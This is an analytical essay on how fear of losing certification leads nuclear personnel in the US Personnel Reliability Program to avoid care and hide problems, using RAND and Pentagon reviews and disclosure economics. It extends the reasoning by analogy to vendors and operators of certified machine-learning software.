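# Fear of losing certification as a reason to hide problems: nuclear personnel and certified machine-learning systems

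## How nuclear personnel are certified and what they must report

The US military's Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) certifies people as fit for duty with nuclear weapons and keeps checking that they remain so. It relies heavily on its own members, who must disclose health, drug and personal problems that might make them unreliable. The official who receives a disclosure can take the member off nuclear duty because of it, so members have a motive to hide problems they are required to report. Companies that build software for uses that need official approval, and the people who operate that software, can be in a similar position when it goes wrong.

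### Who the programme covers and who decides

All the military services follow the common standards in the Department of Defense's manual, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015). The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) reprints that text and adds the Air Force's own rules. Both are based on the view that only people who have shown themselves reliable should get near a nuclear weapon, because an accident or unauthorised act would have grave consequences. The programme is aimed particularly at the insider threat, meaning harm from someone who has legitimate access.

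The programme has two grades of position, critical and controlled. People in critical positions can cause a launch, control the codes, or have both access to a weapon and enough technical knowledge to tamper with it unnoticed. Bomber pilots and missile crews hold critical positions and need a Top Secret clearance. People in controlled positions guard the weapons or have access to them without that technical knowledge, and need only a Secret clearance. Clerks and cooks who have no access are not in the programme.

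At the end of 2016 the programme had 10,603 members, according to *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The Air Force had 5,919 of them, the Navy 3,880, the Marine Corps a few hundred and the Army about a hundred. Another 36,464 people, all Air Force security forces, were in a similar scheme called Arming and Use of Force, which the Air Force adopted during the reforms that followed two critical reviews in 2014. The Department of the Air Force describes the two schemes as functionally the same, with different paperwork.

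To be certified, a candidate goes through a background investigation, a review of health and personnel records, a drug test and a personal interview. An examiner can measure some of the standards, but others call for judgement. Certified personnel must be technically proficient and mentally alert. They must also have emotional stability, "good social adjustment" and a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty.

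The certifying official, usually the unit commander, judges whether a member is reliable. Many people can recommend taking a member off duty, but only the certifying official can order a suspension. On health questions, this officer relies on the competent medical authority, a clinician with special training for the programme, who reads the records and decides which medical facts bear on reliability. The clinician must pass on everything relevant, along with a recommendation, but may describe the facts in general terms to protect the patient's privacy. A reviewing official, one level higher in the chain of command, must approve any permanent removal.

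### Where the information comes from

Nuclear personnel in effect stay certified only as long as no problem comes up. *Identifying Key Workplace Stressors Affecting Twentieth Air Force* (Hardison, Rhodes and colleagues, 2014), a RAND Corporation study of the force that runs the US land-based missiles, describes a continuous process that draws on three sources: what members report about themselves, what they report about each other, and what commanders and medical staff find out on their own.

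Self-reporting is the broadest requirement. Members must tell a supervisor, the unit's programme monitor or the certifying official about any factor that could harm reliability, performance or safety on nuclear duty. This includes medical and mental-health treatment that may affect reliability, on or off the base, and the 2024 Air Force rules expressly include telehealth. Members must also tell a clinic that they are in the programme before it treats them.

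A member must report potentially disqualifying information, which is anything that might affect reliability, whether or not it leads to removal. The Air Force now calls such facts suitability factors. They cover dishonesty, mental and personality disorders, money trouble, crime, drugs, alcohol, sexual harassment and assault, security violations and misuse of computer systems. Few people finish a long career without a divorce, a debt or a bad year that might fall under one of these headings.

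A member must report a colleague who appears to be involved in something that may affect reliability, and can leave it to others to find proof. Members who fail to report themselves or a colleague when required may have their own reliability questioned and face administrative action.

Oversight uncovers some of what people don't report. Members agree to let the certifying official and medical staff review their medical, mental-health, police, employment and credit records. Military members take a drug test every year. Medical staff who find a relevant fact must notify the certifying official at once, before the person next performs nuclear duty. Air Force criminal investigators also pass on relevant facts they find. These checks work best for facts that appear in records. Heavy drinking at home, or a visit to a private therapist who sends no records to the base, may go undetected until the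 member or a colleague mentions it.

Some facts also go unobserved because of how the work is organised. Hardison and colleagues describe missile operators serving in pairs on 24-hour shifts in a sealed underground capsule. For most of that time, each officer's condition is visible only to the other.

The system allows limited confidentiality. A member who has been sexually assaulted can make a restricted report, which keeps the assault confidential from the commander, but must still tell the medical authority about any effect on performance or safety. If necessary, the medical authority tells the certifying official that the member should temporarily come off nuclear duty, without giving the reason.

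### One knee scan, step by step

How the programme works day to day is easiest to see when nobody has done anything wrong. Hardison and colleagues give the example of an airman with a painful knee, under the rules in force during their research in the winter of 2012–13.

A doctor refers the airman to a provider in town for an MRI scan. Because he is going off base for care, his certifying official automatically suspends him from nuclear duty. After the scan, he sees the flight surgeon on base, a military doctor who looks after flying and missile personnel. The flight surgeon reviews the off-base visit and sends the certifying official a recommendation. The airman goes back to work only after the certifying official acts on it.

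An airman who saw an outside provider about his knee was taken off duty mainly because the certifying official and others in the programme did not yet know what the provider had found or prescribed. A visit to a local emergency room had the same effect, as did any new prescription until medical staff had ruled out side effects and allergic reactions. The wait for this information could last a few hours or, in other cases, days or weeks.

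Suspension is less automatic under the current Air Force manual. When treatment, medication or short-term stress might impair someone's performance, the certifying official is notified and decides whether to take the person off duty. Medical staff must immediately report any psychoactive, narcotic or sedating drug that could cloud critical decisions. A scan with no sedation and no new medicine could therefore pass without a suspension today, but that would depend on the commander, and the airman could not be sure of the decision before he made the appointment.

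### Suspension and decertification

Suspension takes a member off nuclear duty while the certifying official looks into a possible problem, but it does not start decertification. It can last up to three months at first, and the certifying official can extend it three months at a time, up to one year in total. The member can return to nuclear duty at any point if the cause no longer exists or no longer affects reliability. If the cause persists and still affects reliability, the Department of the Air Force requires decertification, and the unit must complete the paperwork before the year ends.

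The commander must suspend personnel in some cases. Suspected suicidal behaviour requires suspension until a mental-health assessment is complete. A diagnosis of alcohol use disorder or involvement in an alcohol-related incident requires suspension at a minimum.

Decertification is a formal finding that a person no longer meets the standard. The certifying official has 15 working days from that finding to give the member written reasons. After the review, the reviewing official has 15 working days to notify the member and the certifying official of the outcome. The Air Force destroys the case file if the reviewing official rejects the decertification, but an approved decertification goes on the member's permanent record.

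In most cases the certifying official weighs the whole person. Counselling for a debt, or an honest correction that a member makes before anyone confronts him with a falsehood, counts in his favour. But the manual gives nobody immunity for reporting, and for certain findings it makes decertification mandatory:

- failure of, or refusal to take part in, prescribed treatment after a diagnosis of alcohol use disorder
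- unauthorised trafficking, cultivation, processing, manufacture or sale of controlled or illegal drugs, cannabis products included
- any past use, ever, of a drug that could cause flashbacks
- a diagnosis of severe substance use disorder
- the certifying official's loss of confidence in the person's reliability
- revocation of the person's security clearance
- a positive test for illegal drugs, or for legal drugs without a prescription, that an investigation has substantiated (an Air Force addition)

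Unlike the other grounds on this list, loss of confidence requires no diagnosis, test or offence. It depends only on a change in the commander's opinion of a member, so the member cannot tell from the list beforehand whether a disclosure is safe.

These rules have changed little since April 2024. *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list from the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name), has entries as late as July 2026 and still shows the May 2022 amendment as the latest change to the department-wide manual. Separately, in July 2025 the Department of the Navy (2025) implemented an October 2024 Pentagon memorandum that revised the timing of drug tests. Under the Navy's message, a member who tests positive is suspended during the investigation. If the investigation finds unlawful use or a severe substance use disorder, the member is decertified and cannot be certified again.

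Other decertified members can seek reinstatement once the reason for their removal no longer exists. In the Air Force, the request goes up the chain of command, with recommendations added along the way, and a headquarters office decides. Someone who lost certification over alcohol use disorder must first finish intensive treatment, comply strictly with a year of aftercare and pass a psychological evaluation. Rights to contest the original decision vary by service. ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances, reported in 2025 that the Army and Navy let a member answer the notice of decertification with a written rebuttal, while the Air Force allows only a request for reconsideration afterwards.

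### What removal can cost

The Department of the Air Force calls removal "neither a punitive measure nor the basis for disciplinary action" and adds that it does not necessarily reflect badly on a person's fitness for other work. It also forbids commanders to use the programme simply to avoid risk. This policy does not prevent the practical losses that come with removal.

Suspension is certain to take a person off duty. For a missile operator, that duty is most of the job, normally eight 24-hour alerts a month. Every capsule needs two operators at all times, so colleagues presumably cover the suspended officer's shifts. Hardison and colleagues report that in 2011 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found it not unusual for a tenth of the workforce to be suspended. Suspension that common can hardly be a disgrace in itself, but it does leave a unit short of people, and a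 member who is thinking of seeing a doctor knows that colleagues will have to cover.

There is little evidence on whether suspension or decertification affects pay. The programme's rules contain no pay penalty for either. GAO mentions incentive pay for some Air Force personnel in nuclear positions, and someone who has to leave such a position permanently could lose it. An airman suspended for two days with a sore knee seems less likely to lose pay.

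Careers are less protected, because decertification bars the member from every position that requires certification, and the form goes into the member's official personnel file. The personnel system also records the cause as a code. Alcohol and drugs have separate codes, and another code groups medical reasons with "Emotional, Mental and Personality Disorders". A later commander who screens the file can therefore see that the member lost certification and, in broad terms, why.

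Even a suspension can damage a member's standing, because other people learn of it. The certifying official must tell the member's supervisor about the nature and circumstances of the suspension. The base security office then checks whether the matter should go to the counter-insider threat programme and whether it overlaps with the continuous vetting for the member's security clearance. A problem reported for one purpose can therefore reach people who judge the member for another, and losing the clearance would itself make decertification mandatory.

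### The corresponding terms for machines

A certified machine-learning system is software that an authority has approved for a stated use and whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. That authority, the certifier, can suspend or withdraw its approval, much as a certifying official can remove a person from duty. The vendor is the company that builds and maintains the system, and the operator is the person or unit that uses it. An anomaly is any behaviour that departs from what the approval assumed, whether or not harm followed. If a certifier approved a vehicle-recognition program for use in all weathers and it mislabels trucks in snow, that is an anomaly even if nobody acted on the label. Unlike an airman, the program cannot report its own faults, so the report has to come from the operator who saw the fault or the vendor who found it in the logs.

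## Why silence can pay: the logic of a reporting disincentive

A reporting disincentive is an unwelcome consequence of reporting that a person could have avoided by staying silent. Suppose an airman with a bad knee tells the base that he saw an outside doctor, and is taken off duty for days as a result. The days off duty are a reporting disincentive if he could have kept the visit quiet. The knee pain is not, because he has it whether or not he tells anyone. If he has already failed a drug test, his commander will hear of it anyway, so he loses little by reporting it first, however severe the consequences. A consequence can discourage reporting even if nobody intends it as a punishment.

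### Five behaviours

People who complain that a unit hides its problems may mean any of five things:

- Not seeking a diagnosis. A member who sleeps badly stays away from the clinic, and so never has a finding to report.
- Knowing and not telling. A member gets a diagnosis from a private doctor, or knows how much he drinks, and keeps it from the programme.
- Not reporting a colleague. The colleague would bear the removal. The witness would lose a friend and perhaps have to work some of that friend's shifts.
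- Not passing a report on. A supervisor hears about a problem and takes it no further. The member has done what the rules ask, but the certifying official learns nothing.
- Reporting a false problem to escape duty, which nuclear personnel call "playing the card". Removal is what this member wants.

Operators and vendors of certified software can also hide problems. A vendor can skip a test that would reveal a fault, and an operator's supervisor can hold back a fault report.

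These behaviours need different remedies. A tougher penalty for concealment may persuade someone who knows he has a problem to report it. It gives someone who only suspects a problem no reason to see a doctor, and may give him a reason not to. Making removal less painful encourages false reports as well as honest ones.

### When silence is the cheaper choice

Someone who simply compares costs will stay silent when

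R > p × S + H

Here R is what the person loses by reporting, p is the chance that their silence is discovered, and S is everything they lose if it is. H is the harm from the unreported problem that the person counts as their own, including harm to their health and any distress at putting others in danger. H leaves out danger to others that does not trouble them, which could be most of the danger with nuclear weapons.

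In a hypothetical case, a missile operator's private doctor prescribes a sedating pill for insomnia and sends no records to the base. We can measure how bad each outcome would be for the operator by how many days' pay they would give up to avoid it.

If he reports the pill, he sees an 80% chance of a short suspension, which he would give up 3 days' pay to avoid, and a 20% chance that the matter drags on and damages his career, which he would give up 38 days' pay to avoid. The expected cost of reporting, R, is therefore 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 38, or 10 days' pay. If he says nothing, he sees a 10% chance of discovery, at a cost of 60 days' pay. He puts the harm to himself and his worry about making a mistake on alert at 2 days' pay. The expected cost of silence is 0.1 × 60 + 2, or 8 days' pay, so he stays silent.

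| Change to the example | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | Silence |
| Chance of discovery rises from 10% to 15% | 10 | 11 | Report |
| Loss on discovery rises from 60 to 90 | 10 | 11 | Report |
| He puts the harm at 5 instead of 2 | 10 | 11 | Report |
| His commander convinces him that the suspension will be short | 3 | 8 | Report |
| Loss on discovery rises to 90, but the chance of discovery falls to 2% | 10 | 3.8 | Silence |

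Penalties do little when discovery is unlikely. If the chance of discovery is 2%, fear of it would make the operator report only if he stood to lose more than 400 days' pay. Most of his expected loss from reporting comes from the one-in-five chance he sees of it going badly. Even if a commander returns nearly everyone to duty within days, this won't encourage reporting if the members don't believe it.

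The choice also gets harder with time. After a month of silence, reporting the pill means admitting the month's delay, which can itself count against him, so R rises even though the pill is the same. A penalty meant to discourage silence can therefore discourage someone who has already stayed silent from reporting.

When someone witnesses a colleague's problem, p is the chance that somebody can show the witness knew about it. That chance is usually smaller than the chance that the problem itself comes out.

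If shame counts toward R and a sense of duty toward H, the inequality can be made to fit any choice after the fact. It is therefore more useful for predicting whether a rule change will make people more or less likely to report problems than for explaining why one person kept quiet.

### A discount for those who come forward

Kaplow and Shavell (1994) study a similar choice in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. They begin with an authority that examines people at random. An offender who faces a probability p of examination and a sanction s expects to lose p × s. If offenders can instead come forward, pay a smaller sanction r and escape examination, they will confess whenever r is no greater than p × s. This is the condition for reporting in the inequality above with H set to zero.

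If the fine is $1,000 and the chance of examination is 10%, the fine for those who confess can be at most $100. That is a discount of 90%, or $900, and in general the discount is s × (1 − p) for a fine s and a probability of examination p. The discount does not encourage offending, because someone deciding whether to break the rule faces an expected cost of $100 with or without it. But the authority saves the expense of examining people who confess, and those people pay a fixed amount instead of risking the full fine. Kaplow and Shavell prove that for any scheme without self-reporting, there is one with self-reporting that produces the same behaviour and costs less to enforce, as long as handling the reports is cheap enough.

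They also consider why many offenders stay silent. The discount may be too small given the odds of discovery, and they judge that real discounts are often modest even when punishment is far from certain. Some people underestimate the odds or the sanction, or don't realise what they have done. Others know from their own circumstances that discovery is unlikely. The missile operator with the private doctor belongs to this last group, since his chance of discovery may be far below his unit's average.

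The theory fits drug use by nuclear personnel fairly well. A penalty may deter drug use, and Kaplow and Shavell mention employers who treat staff more favourably if they admit to it. The theory fits illness and exhaustion badly. An authority can set a fine at any level, but the length of a suspension should depend on how long the person is unfit, whether he reported the problem or someone else discovered it. If a sedative makes an operator unsafe for a month, his commander can't send him back to the capsule after three days as a reward for honesty.

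There is also nothing to deter, since leniency toward people with insomnia will not cause more insomnia. Kaplow and Shavell's model does not include removing someone to protect other people, which economists call incapacitation. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) covers incapacitation and self-reporting under separate headings.

Confessing also affects scrutiny differently in the two settings. When Kaplow and Shavell extend their model to several offences, the authority most often examines people who admit to nothing. It examines some who admit to lesser offences, because they might be hiding something more serious, but never those who admit to the worst ones. In the nuclear programme, a report opens an inquiry, so members who report tend to receive the closest scrutiny.

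Keeping the operator off alert while the pill clouds his judgement protects people, but some burdens of removal protect no one. Examples are a week's wait for paperwork after the doctor has cleared him and his colleagues' resentment at covering his shifts. A commander who reduced these burdens by the equivalent of a little more than two days' pay would give the operator enough reason to report, without putting an impaired officer on duty. Immunity schemes act on the same side of the inequality, by reducing what a person loses by reporting.

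### Why silence does not look like bad news

A certifying official could in principle remove the incentive to stay silent by assuming the worst of anyone who says nothing. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates this with boxes of apples. Each box can hold up to 100, and the seller knows how many are inside. He may not lie, but he may say as little as he likes. If he states that a box holds at least six apples, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. They assume a box with no label is empty. Because the seller can foresee this, his best course is to state the true number.

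Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman trying to persuade a buyer, and suggests that it could also apply to a regulated firm and its regulator. The decision-maker assumes that anything held back is very unfavourable, so the other side discloses everything. This works only if the decision-maker can tell that something is missing. Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only a few of the available facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. A certifier who reads a vendor's ten best test results out of a thousand would need to be equally suspicious, and to know that the other 990 existed.

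Outsiders often cannot tell whether there was anything to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not change their firm's future earnings. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, restates an answer that later work has built on. Some sellers have no information and cannot prove it, so a seller with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one of them.

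Smith illustrates this effect with student grades in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only students above 3.8 disclose theirs. The silent students average 2.9, so anyone above 2.9 does better by disclosing. Once those students disclose, the silent average falls to 2.45, and the process continues until everyone has disclosed.

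Now suppose that half the students have no transcript to show. In Dye's model, disclosure stops at the grade T that equals the average of everyone who is silent:

T = [q × μ + (1 − q) × F × L] / [q + (1 − q) × F]

Here q is the share of students without a transcript, and μ is the overall average, 3.0. F is the share of students whose grades fall below T, and L is the average grade of that group. When q is one half, T is about 2.83. A student with a 2.2 average can hide his transcript and have employers treat him as a 2.83, because most silent students really have no transcript. If only a tenth of students lack a transcript, T drops to about 2.48, and hiding the transcript helps him less.

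Silence is safer still in a nuclear unit, because most members have nothing to report. Suppose 10 members out of 100 have a serious problem and five of them report it. Five of the 95 silent members then have a problem, so an official who knew these figures would put the chance that a silent member has a problem at about 5%, half the rate for the whole unit. The five who are hiding a problem benefit from that lower estimate.

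Real people may be less suspicious of silence than they should be. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment in which some players decided whether to disclose information to others. They disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many recipients were not sceptical enough about what was withheld unless they got repeated feedback. Certifying officials probably get little such feedback, since they don't find out about problems that stay hidden.

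Heavier penalties do not always help either. Dye (2015) models a seller who has a duty to disclose and must pay damages to buyers if an investigation shows that he withheld something. Over a wide range of conditions, raising the damages leads to less disclosure. Buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset the seller has said nothing about, which makes silence more profitable. The result holds only if the seller expects to pay less in damages than the buyer overpaid. It could apply to a software vendor whose customers can sue, but it has little bearing on nuclear personnel, because the penalties they face do not compensate anyone.

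### Why people may prefer not to look

People can report only what they know, so one way to avoid having to report a problem is not to look for it. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model firms that can pay to learn how harmful their products are. Where disclosure is voluntary, a firm can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. Where it is mandatory, the firm must publish both, so the information is worth less to it. Fewer firms then pay to learn their risks, but customers learn more from each firm that does. Either rule can leave society better off, depending on which effect is larger. Under the mandatory rule, customers assume that a silent firm does not know its product's risk, and they treat the product as average.

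The same thing can happen with a medical test. Suppose another operator thinks there is a 30% chance that he has sleep apnoea, a breathing disorder that disturbs sleep. If he has it, treatment would be worth 6 days' pay to him. If he could keep the result to himself, the test would be worth 0.3 × 6, or 1.8 days' pay. If he must report a positive result, and reporting costs him 10 days' pay, the test is worth 0.3 × (6 − 10), or minus 1.2 days' pay. He is then better off not taking the test, so any apnoea goes untreated and his certifying official learns nothing.

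Economists disagree about how far this counts against a duty to disclose. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that such a duty is desirable for sellers, because sellers who may keep silent have too strong an incentive to gather information. A later article, *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, finds that mandatory disclosure falls short of the ideal when owners know more than buyers even before they investigate. Those owners are closer to the position of a member with symptoms or an engineer who already suspects a fault.

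The disincentive depends largely on whether the authority can make people look for problems. Polinsky and Shavell point out that if a government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, mandatory disclosure would no longer discourage investigation. The nuclear programme's annual drug test provides roughly that control for drug use, but depression and exhaustion are harder to test for on a schedule.

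Product rules have similar gaps. US regulations require makers to test bicycle brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. If a certifier required tests of vehicle-recognition software only in fair weather, the vendor could honestly say it knew of no problems in snow.

### Two units with the same problems

Suppose two units each have 100 members, ten of whom have a problem that should temporarily take them off duty. In Unit A, people trust the commander, and eight of the ten come forward. In Unit B, only two do, and the other eight either keep quiet or have avoided finding out.

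| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Members with a serious problem | 10 | 10 |
| Members who report it and come off duty | 8 | 2 |
| Members still on duty | 92 | 98 |
| Unfit members still on duty | 2 | 8 |
| Unfit share of those on duty | 2.2% | 8.2% |

A person on duty in Unit B is nearly four times as likely to be unfit as one in the other unit. Yet a certifier who saw only the reports and staffing figures would prefer Unit B, because it has a quarter as many known problems and six more people available for duty. Its records look the same as those of a healthy unit in which only two members had a problem and both reported it.

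The mistake may persist. If each hidden problem has a 10% chance of coming to light within a year, Unit B has a 43% chance of getting through the year with none discovered. If its commander is praised for that record, supervisors in Unit A have a reason to stop passing reports on. In Unit B, where suspensions are rare, anyone who does report will stand out more, so reporting will hurt them more.

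An independent check would tell the two units apart more reliably. If outside doctors examined 25 randomly chosen members on duty in each unit, and could recognise the problem, they would find on average about two cases per check in Unit B and about one case in every two checks in Unit A.

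## Evidence that nuclear personnel avoided medical and mental-health care

Two research teams talked to groups of nuclear personnel shortly before the 2014 reforms. Both heard that some members put off seeing a doctor, but neither counted how many. The clearest reason they heard was that a suspension would leave colleagues to cover the missing person's shifts. Fear of decertification may also have contributed, but neither team measured it separately.

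### What the 2014 review team heard

The first body of evidence is the Independent Review of the nuclear forces, which Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered and the Department of Defense (2014) completed in June of that year. The team visited six Navy and seven Air Force nuclear sites, along with headquarters and support organisations, and listened to personnel from first-term sailors and airmen to senior commanders. The reviewers based their professional judgements on what they had heard and on their own experience. They were as interested in perceptions as in facts, reasoning that people act on what they believe.

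The reviewers heard the same complaint at base after base, which is fair evidence that it was common. The complaints can't establish how many people missed an appointment or became ill as a result, and the reviewers give no figures for either.

Nuclear personnel could be suspended for a broken finger or a sprained ankle, because they might make the injury worse at work. They could also be suspended for an eye appointment, because the examiner might dilate their pupils and leave them sensitive to light. Air Force and Navy units widely suspended people for off-base medical and dental appointments, even for physical therapy and routine dental work, although neither the Pentagon nor the services required it. At some bases, members with on-base appointments had to hand over an identity card or badge to collect their medical records, then wait until the clinic's programme monitor told the unit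 that nothing potentially disqualifying had happened.

The reviewers report that, as an unintended consequence, some especially conscientious members went without exams and treatment they needed, for conditions that common sense suggests would not have affected their reliability. The reviewers attribute this to the members' sense of their role on the team and their obligation to the people they served with, and do not mention fear of decertification.

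Duty to the team still counts as a reason not to report problems, because a member who stayed away from the clinic could spare colleagues extra shifts. But this worry differs from fear of losing one's own position. A promise that nobody would be decertified over an eye exam would have done little to relieve it, and a quick return to duty would have helped more. Members who didn't care about their colleagues wouldn't have felt this pressure, so those who skipped care may have been among the people the programme most wanted to keep.

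The reviewers' examples are mostly trivial, and an untreated sprain is unlikely to endanger a nuclear weapon. But patients can't always tell a trivial symptom from a serious one before seeing a doctor.

The reviewers also thought that the programme concentrated on the wrong risks. Commanders were supposed to use it to watch for strain from money, family and career, but it had turned into an intensive check of medical records. In 2010 a Defense Science Board task force asked commanders and programme monitors to compare the risk to nuclear systems from a new prescription or a first dose of an over-the-counter medicine with the risk from stress over work, family or finances. They considered stress by far the greater concern, and the people interviewed in 2014 agreed. Stress is also easier to hide, because it leaves no prescription to find.

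The reviewers judged the Navy's treatment of crews on operational missile submarines more reasonable, while Navy and Marine security and maintenance staff on shore had the same frustrations as their Air Force counterparts. The finding about avoided care therefore probably applies better to air bases and shore facilities than to submarines at sea.

### What missile personnel told RAND

Hardison and colleagues describe in more detail how the pressure worked. In the winter of 2012–13 they held 30 discussion groups, ten at each of the three US bases for land-based missiles. The 127 participants included 15 spouses. Invitations went out by email through supervisors, in one case only the day before, and attendance was voluntary. Each session began with open questions about life and work, and the researchers asked about the PRP later if nobody had brought it up.

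Some participants had avoided doctors or mental-health professionals because of how units treated suspended people. Supervisors sometimes gave suspended people unpleasant jobs, such as cleaning bathrooms, alongside people being punished for offences like drink-driving. A suspended airman could expect colleagues to assume that he had also done something wrong.

Guilt also kept people from seeking care, because a suspension could mean that a colleague lost a day off. Many participants were unwilling to deal with medical problems they considered minor. One man needed counselling with his wife to save their marriage, but was ashamed to tell his commander why he would be off duty. Another participant described a colleague who repeatedly put off seeing a doctor about abdominal pain because he did not want to be suspended. When he finally went, he had a life-threatening condition that should have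 been treated much earlier. That case is second-hand, and it is the only one in either study in which delay clearly put someone's life at risk.

Participants added that none of this led people to come to work unfit. Hardison and colleagues took that as a sign that members believed in the programme, but still advised leaders to ease the pressure. The participants' claim may be unreliable, because a missile operator with an undiagnosed illness may not know that he is unfit. Participants who had worked through a health problem also had little reason to admit, even to outside researchers, that it had made them unsafe.

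The researchers could not estimate how common avoiding care was, because their questionnaires did not ask whether anyone had put it off. Only 14 of the 127 participants wrote about the programme as a separate topic, and that category includes complaints about paperwork and colleagues who faked problems as well as avoided care. However, the researchers counted complaints about short-handed units under staffing, one of the most common concerns, even when suspensions had caused the shortage.

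The questionnaires do help explain the guilt. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), missile operators and every rank group of security forces averaged 4.9 for the statement "We are understaffed." Junior security forces averaged 4.2, where 4 meant "most of the time", when asked how often they learned that the programme had kept a colleague off duty. An airman in such a unit who went to the dentist could probably guess which colleague would have to work in his place.

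Missile operators also agreed more strongly than any other group (average 4.4) that it would be bad to tell a supervisor about the parts of the job that bothered them. The question was about complaints rather than health, but an officer who thinks it unwise to complain about the job will probably also hesitate to tell the same supervisor about depression.

The participant comment that comes closest to expressing fear of decertification is, in the researchers' paraphrase, "If you go to mental health, you're done." They grouped it with complaints that leaders and peers punished people for being suspended or urged them to avoid suspension. "Done" might mean decertified, or it might mean that the person has lost the unit's respect.

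Security forces also regarded the programme as a "career killer", but they may have meant that joining it harmed a career, not that being removed from it did. Hardison and colleagues mention this view together with the belief that the Air Force sent people to missile jobs as a punishment. Another participant complained that, with a PRP code on their records, "we can never do anything besides PRP ever in our career." People who saw the programme this way had less to fear from removal, and some might have welcomed it.

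### How common suspension was

Suspension was routine in the nuclear forces. Hardison and colleagues take their figure of a tenth of the workforce from the Defense Science Board's *Independent Assessment of the Air Force Nuclear Enterprise* (2011). The Board also called the programme's practices "a clear demonstration of distrust" that reduced productivity and created needless work for units, medical staff and inspectors.

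The Board said only that this level was not unusual, which does not make it an average. The 10% must also have included people who were off duty for very different reasons. Air Force planners assumed lower rates. A 2011 study of security staffing at the missile bases allowed 8% extra for people disqualified under the programme, and a 2012 study of missile operators allowed 4.9%. Hardison and colleagues could find no justification for either figure.

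Small errors in these allowances affect people's days off. Suppose a base needs 100 security staff on duty, and planners assign 108 to allow for suspensions. If 10% of the 108 are suspended, about 97 remain, and three others have to work when they should be resting. The example ignores leave and ordinary sickness, which would make the shortage worse.

Inspections gave commanders their own reason to suspend people freely. The Department of Defense reviewers describe inspectors who went through years of records for hundreds of people and might find one who had returned to duty without the proper procedure. Commanders risked a bad inspection if they skipped a step, whereas an unnecessary suspension meant losing a worker for a while. The Air Force's leadership accepted part of this criticism. Major General Garrett Harencak, who oversaw nuclear matters on the Air Staff, said the programme had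 "become overly bureaucratic," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Healthy Crew*.

A subordinate who saw this could reasonably conclude that suspension was likely whatever the doctor found. After RAND's research, the Air Force eliminated local policies that went against the programme's purpose, so the earlier evidence may overstate how readily commanders suspend people now.

### How many people lost their certification

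Decertification appears to be much rarer. Air Force figures from 2019 show that 1.5% of certified airmen in its Global Strike Command, which runs the missile and bomber forces, lost their certification for any reason, and 0.39% lost it for mental health.

Most certified airmen presumably did not need mental-health care, so these rates are of little use to someone deciding whether to see a therapist. That person needs to know how often people who sought care lost their certification. The figures do not show this directly, but they set an upper limit. Suppose that 10% of certified airmen, or 1,000 out of 10,000, sought mental-health care during the period the figures cover. If all 39 people decertified for mental health were among them, 3.9% of those who sought care lost their certification for that reason. The risk was lower if some of the 39 had never sought care and came to their commander's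 attention after a crisis.

The 10% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Share of certified airmen who sought care | Most that could have been decertified for mental health |
|---|---|
| 2% | 19.5% |
| 5% | 7.8% |
| 10% | 3.9% |
| 20% | 2.0% |

If fear had kept nearly everyone away and only 2% sought care, almost one in five of those who sought it could have lost certification. The limit also covers only removals that the Air Force attributed to mental health. Alcohol use or a general loss of confidence might have led a commander to remove someone who was in therapy. If all 150 decertifications had fallen on the 1,000 people who sought care, 15% of them would have lost certification, but that is far-fetched because some of the 150 presumably used drugs or broke rules without ever seeing a therapist.

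A limit of 3.9% would probably reassure many people if they believed it. If the missile operator with insomnia in the earlier example put the chance of damage to his career at 3.9% instead of 20%, his cost of reporting would fall from 10 days' pay to about 4.4. Staying silent costs him 8 days' pay, so he would report. However, a long suspension might hurt his career without ending in decertification, and the 2019 rates don't include suspensions.

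He could also object that the rate covers only people whose problems became known. Suppose that, besides the 1,000 airmen who sought care, another 100 with serious conditions stayed away, and that half of them would have lost their certification if they had come forward. The recorded rate would still be 3.9%, but if all 1,100 had come forward, 89 of them, or 8.1%, would have lost their certification. The 100 who stayed away would have faced a 50% risk by coming forward, so a published rate of 3.9% would have misled them.

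We would therefore expect a low rate of decertification if commanders are lenient, but also if the people they would remove have learned to avoid the clinic. An anonymous survey of symptoms and treatment among certified airmen could help distinguish these explanations, because it would reach people who had told nobody else.

The 2019 figures are more encouraging for people with milder problems. If at least 5% of certified airmen sought mental-health care, more than nine in ten of those who did avoided decertification on mental-health grounds, so it would be wrong to believe that everyone who seeks care loses certification. Someone who wants a few sessions of counselling after a divorce probably faces a lower risk than the average person who seeks care.

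### Stigma and access to care

Airmen outside the nuclear forces also avoid mental-health care, so the PRP can't be the whole explanation. *Combating the Enemy Within* (Karns, 2013), an Air War College paper, reports a 2011 Air Force survey with more than 62,000 respondents. Over half were somewhat or absolutely certain that an airman who sought mental-health care would face stigma from co-workers or supervisors. This belief was most common among junior and mid-level enlisted airmen, at 61%, compared with 52% of senior enlisted airmen.

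Three-quarters of respondents said that being looked down on by co-workers would affect their willingness to seek care at least somewhat. In a separate survey in 2008, one airman in eight believed that a mental-health appointment would definitely hurt their career. The questions differ too much for a strict comparison, since "definitely" sets a higher bar than "somewhat". But the apparent pattern of more concern about colleagues than careers resembles what missile personnel told RAND. Shame and loyalty to colleagues came up more clearly in their accounts than the loss of certification.

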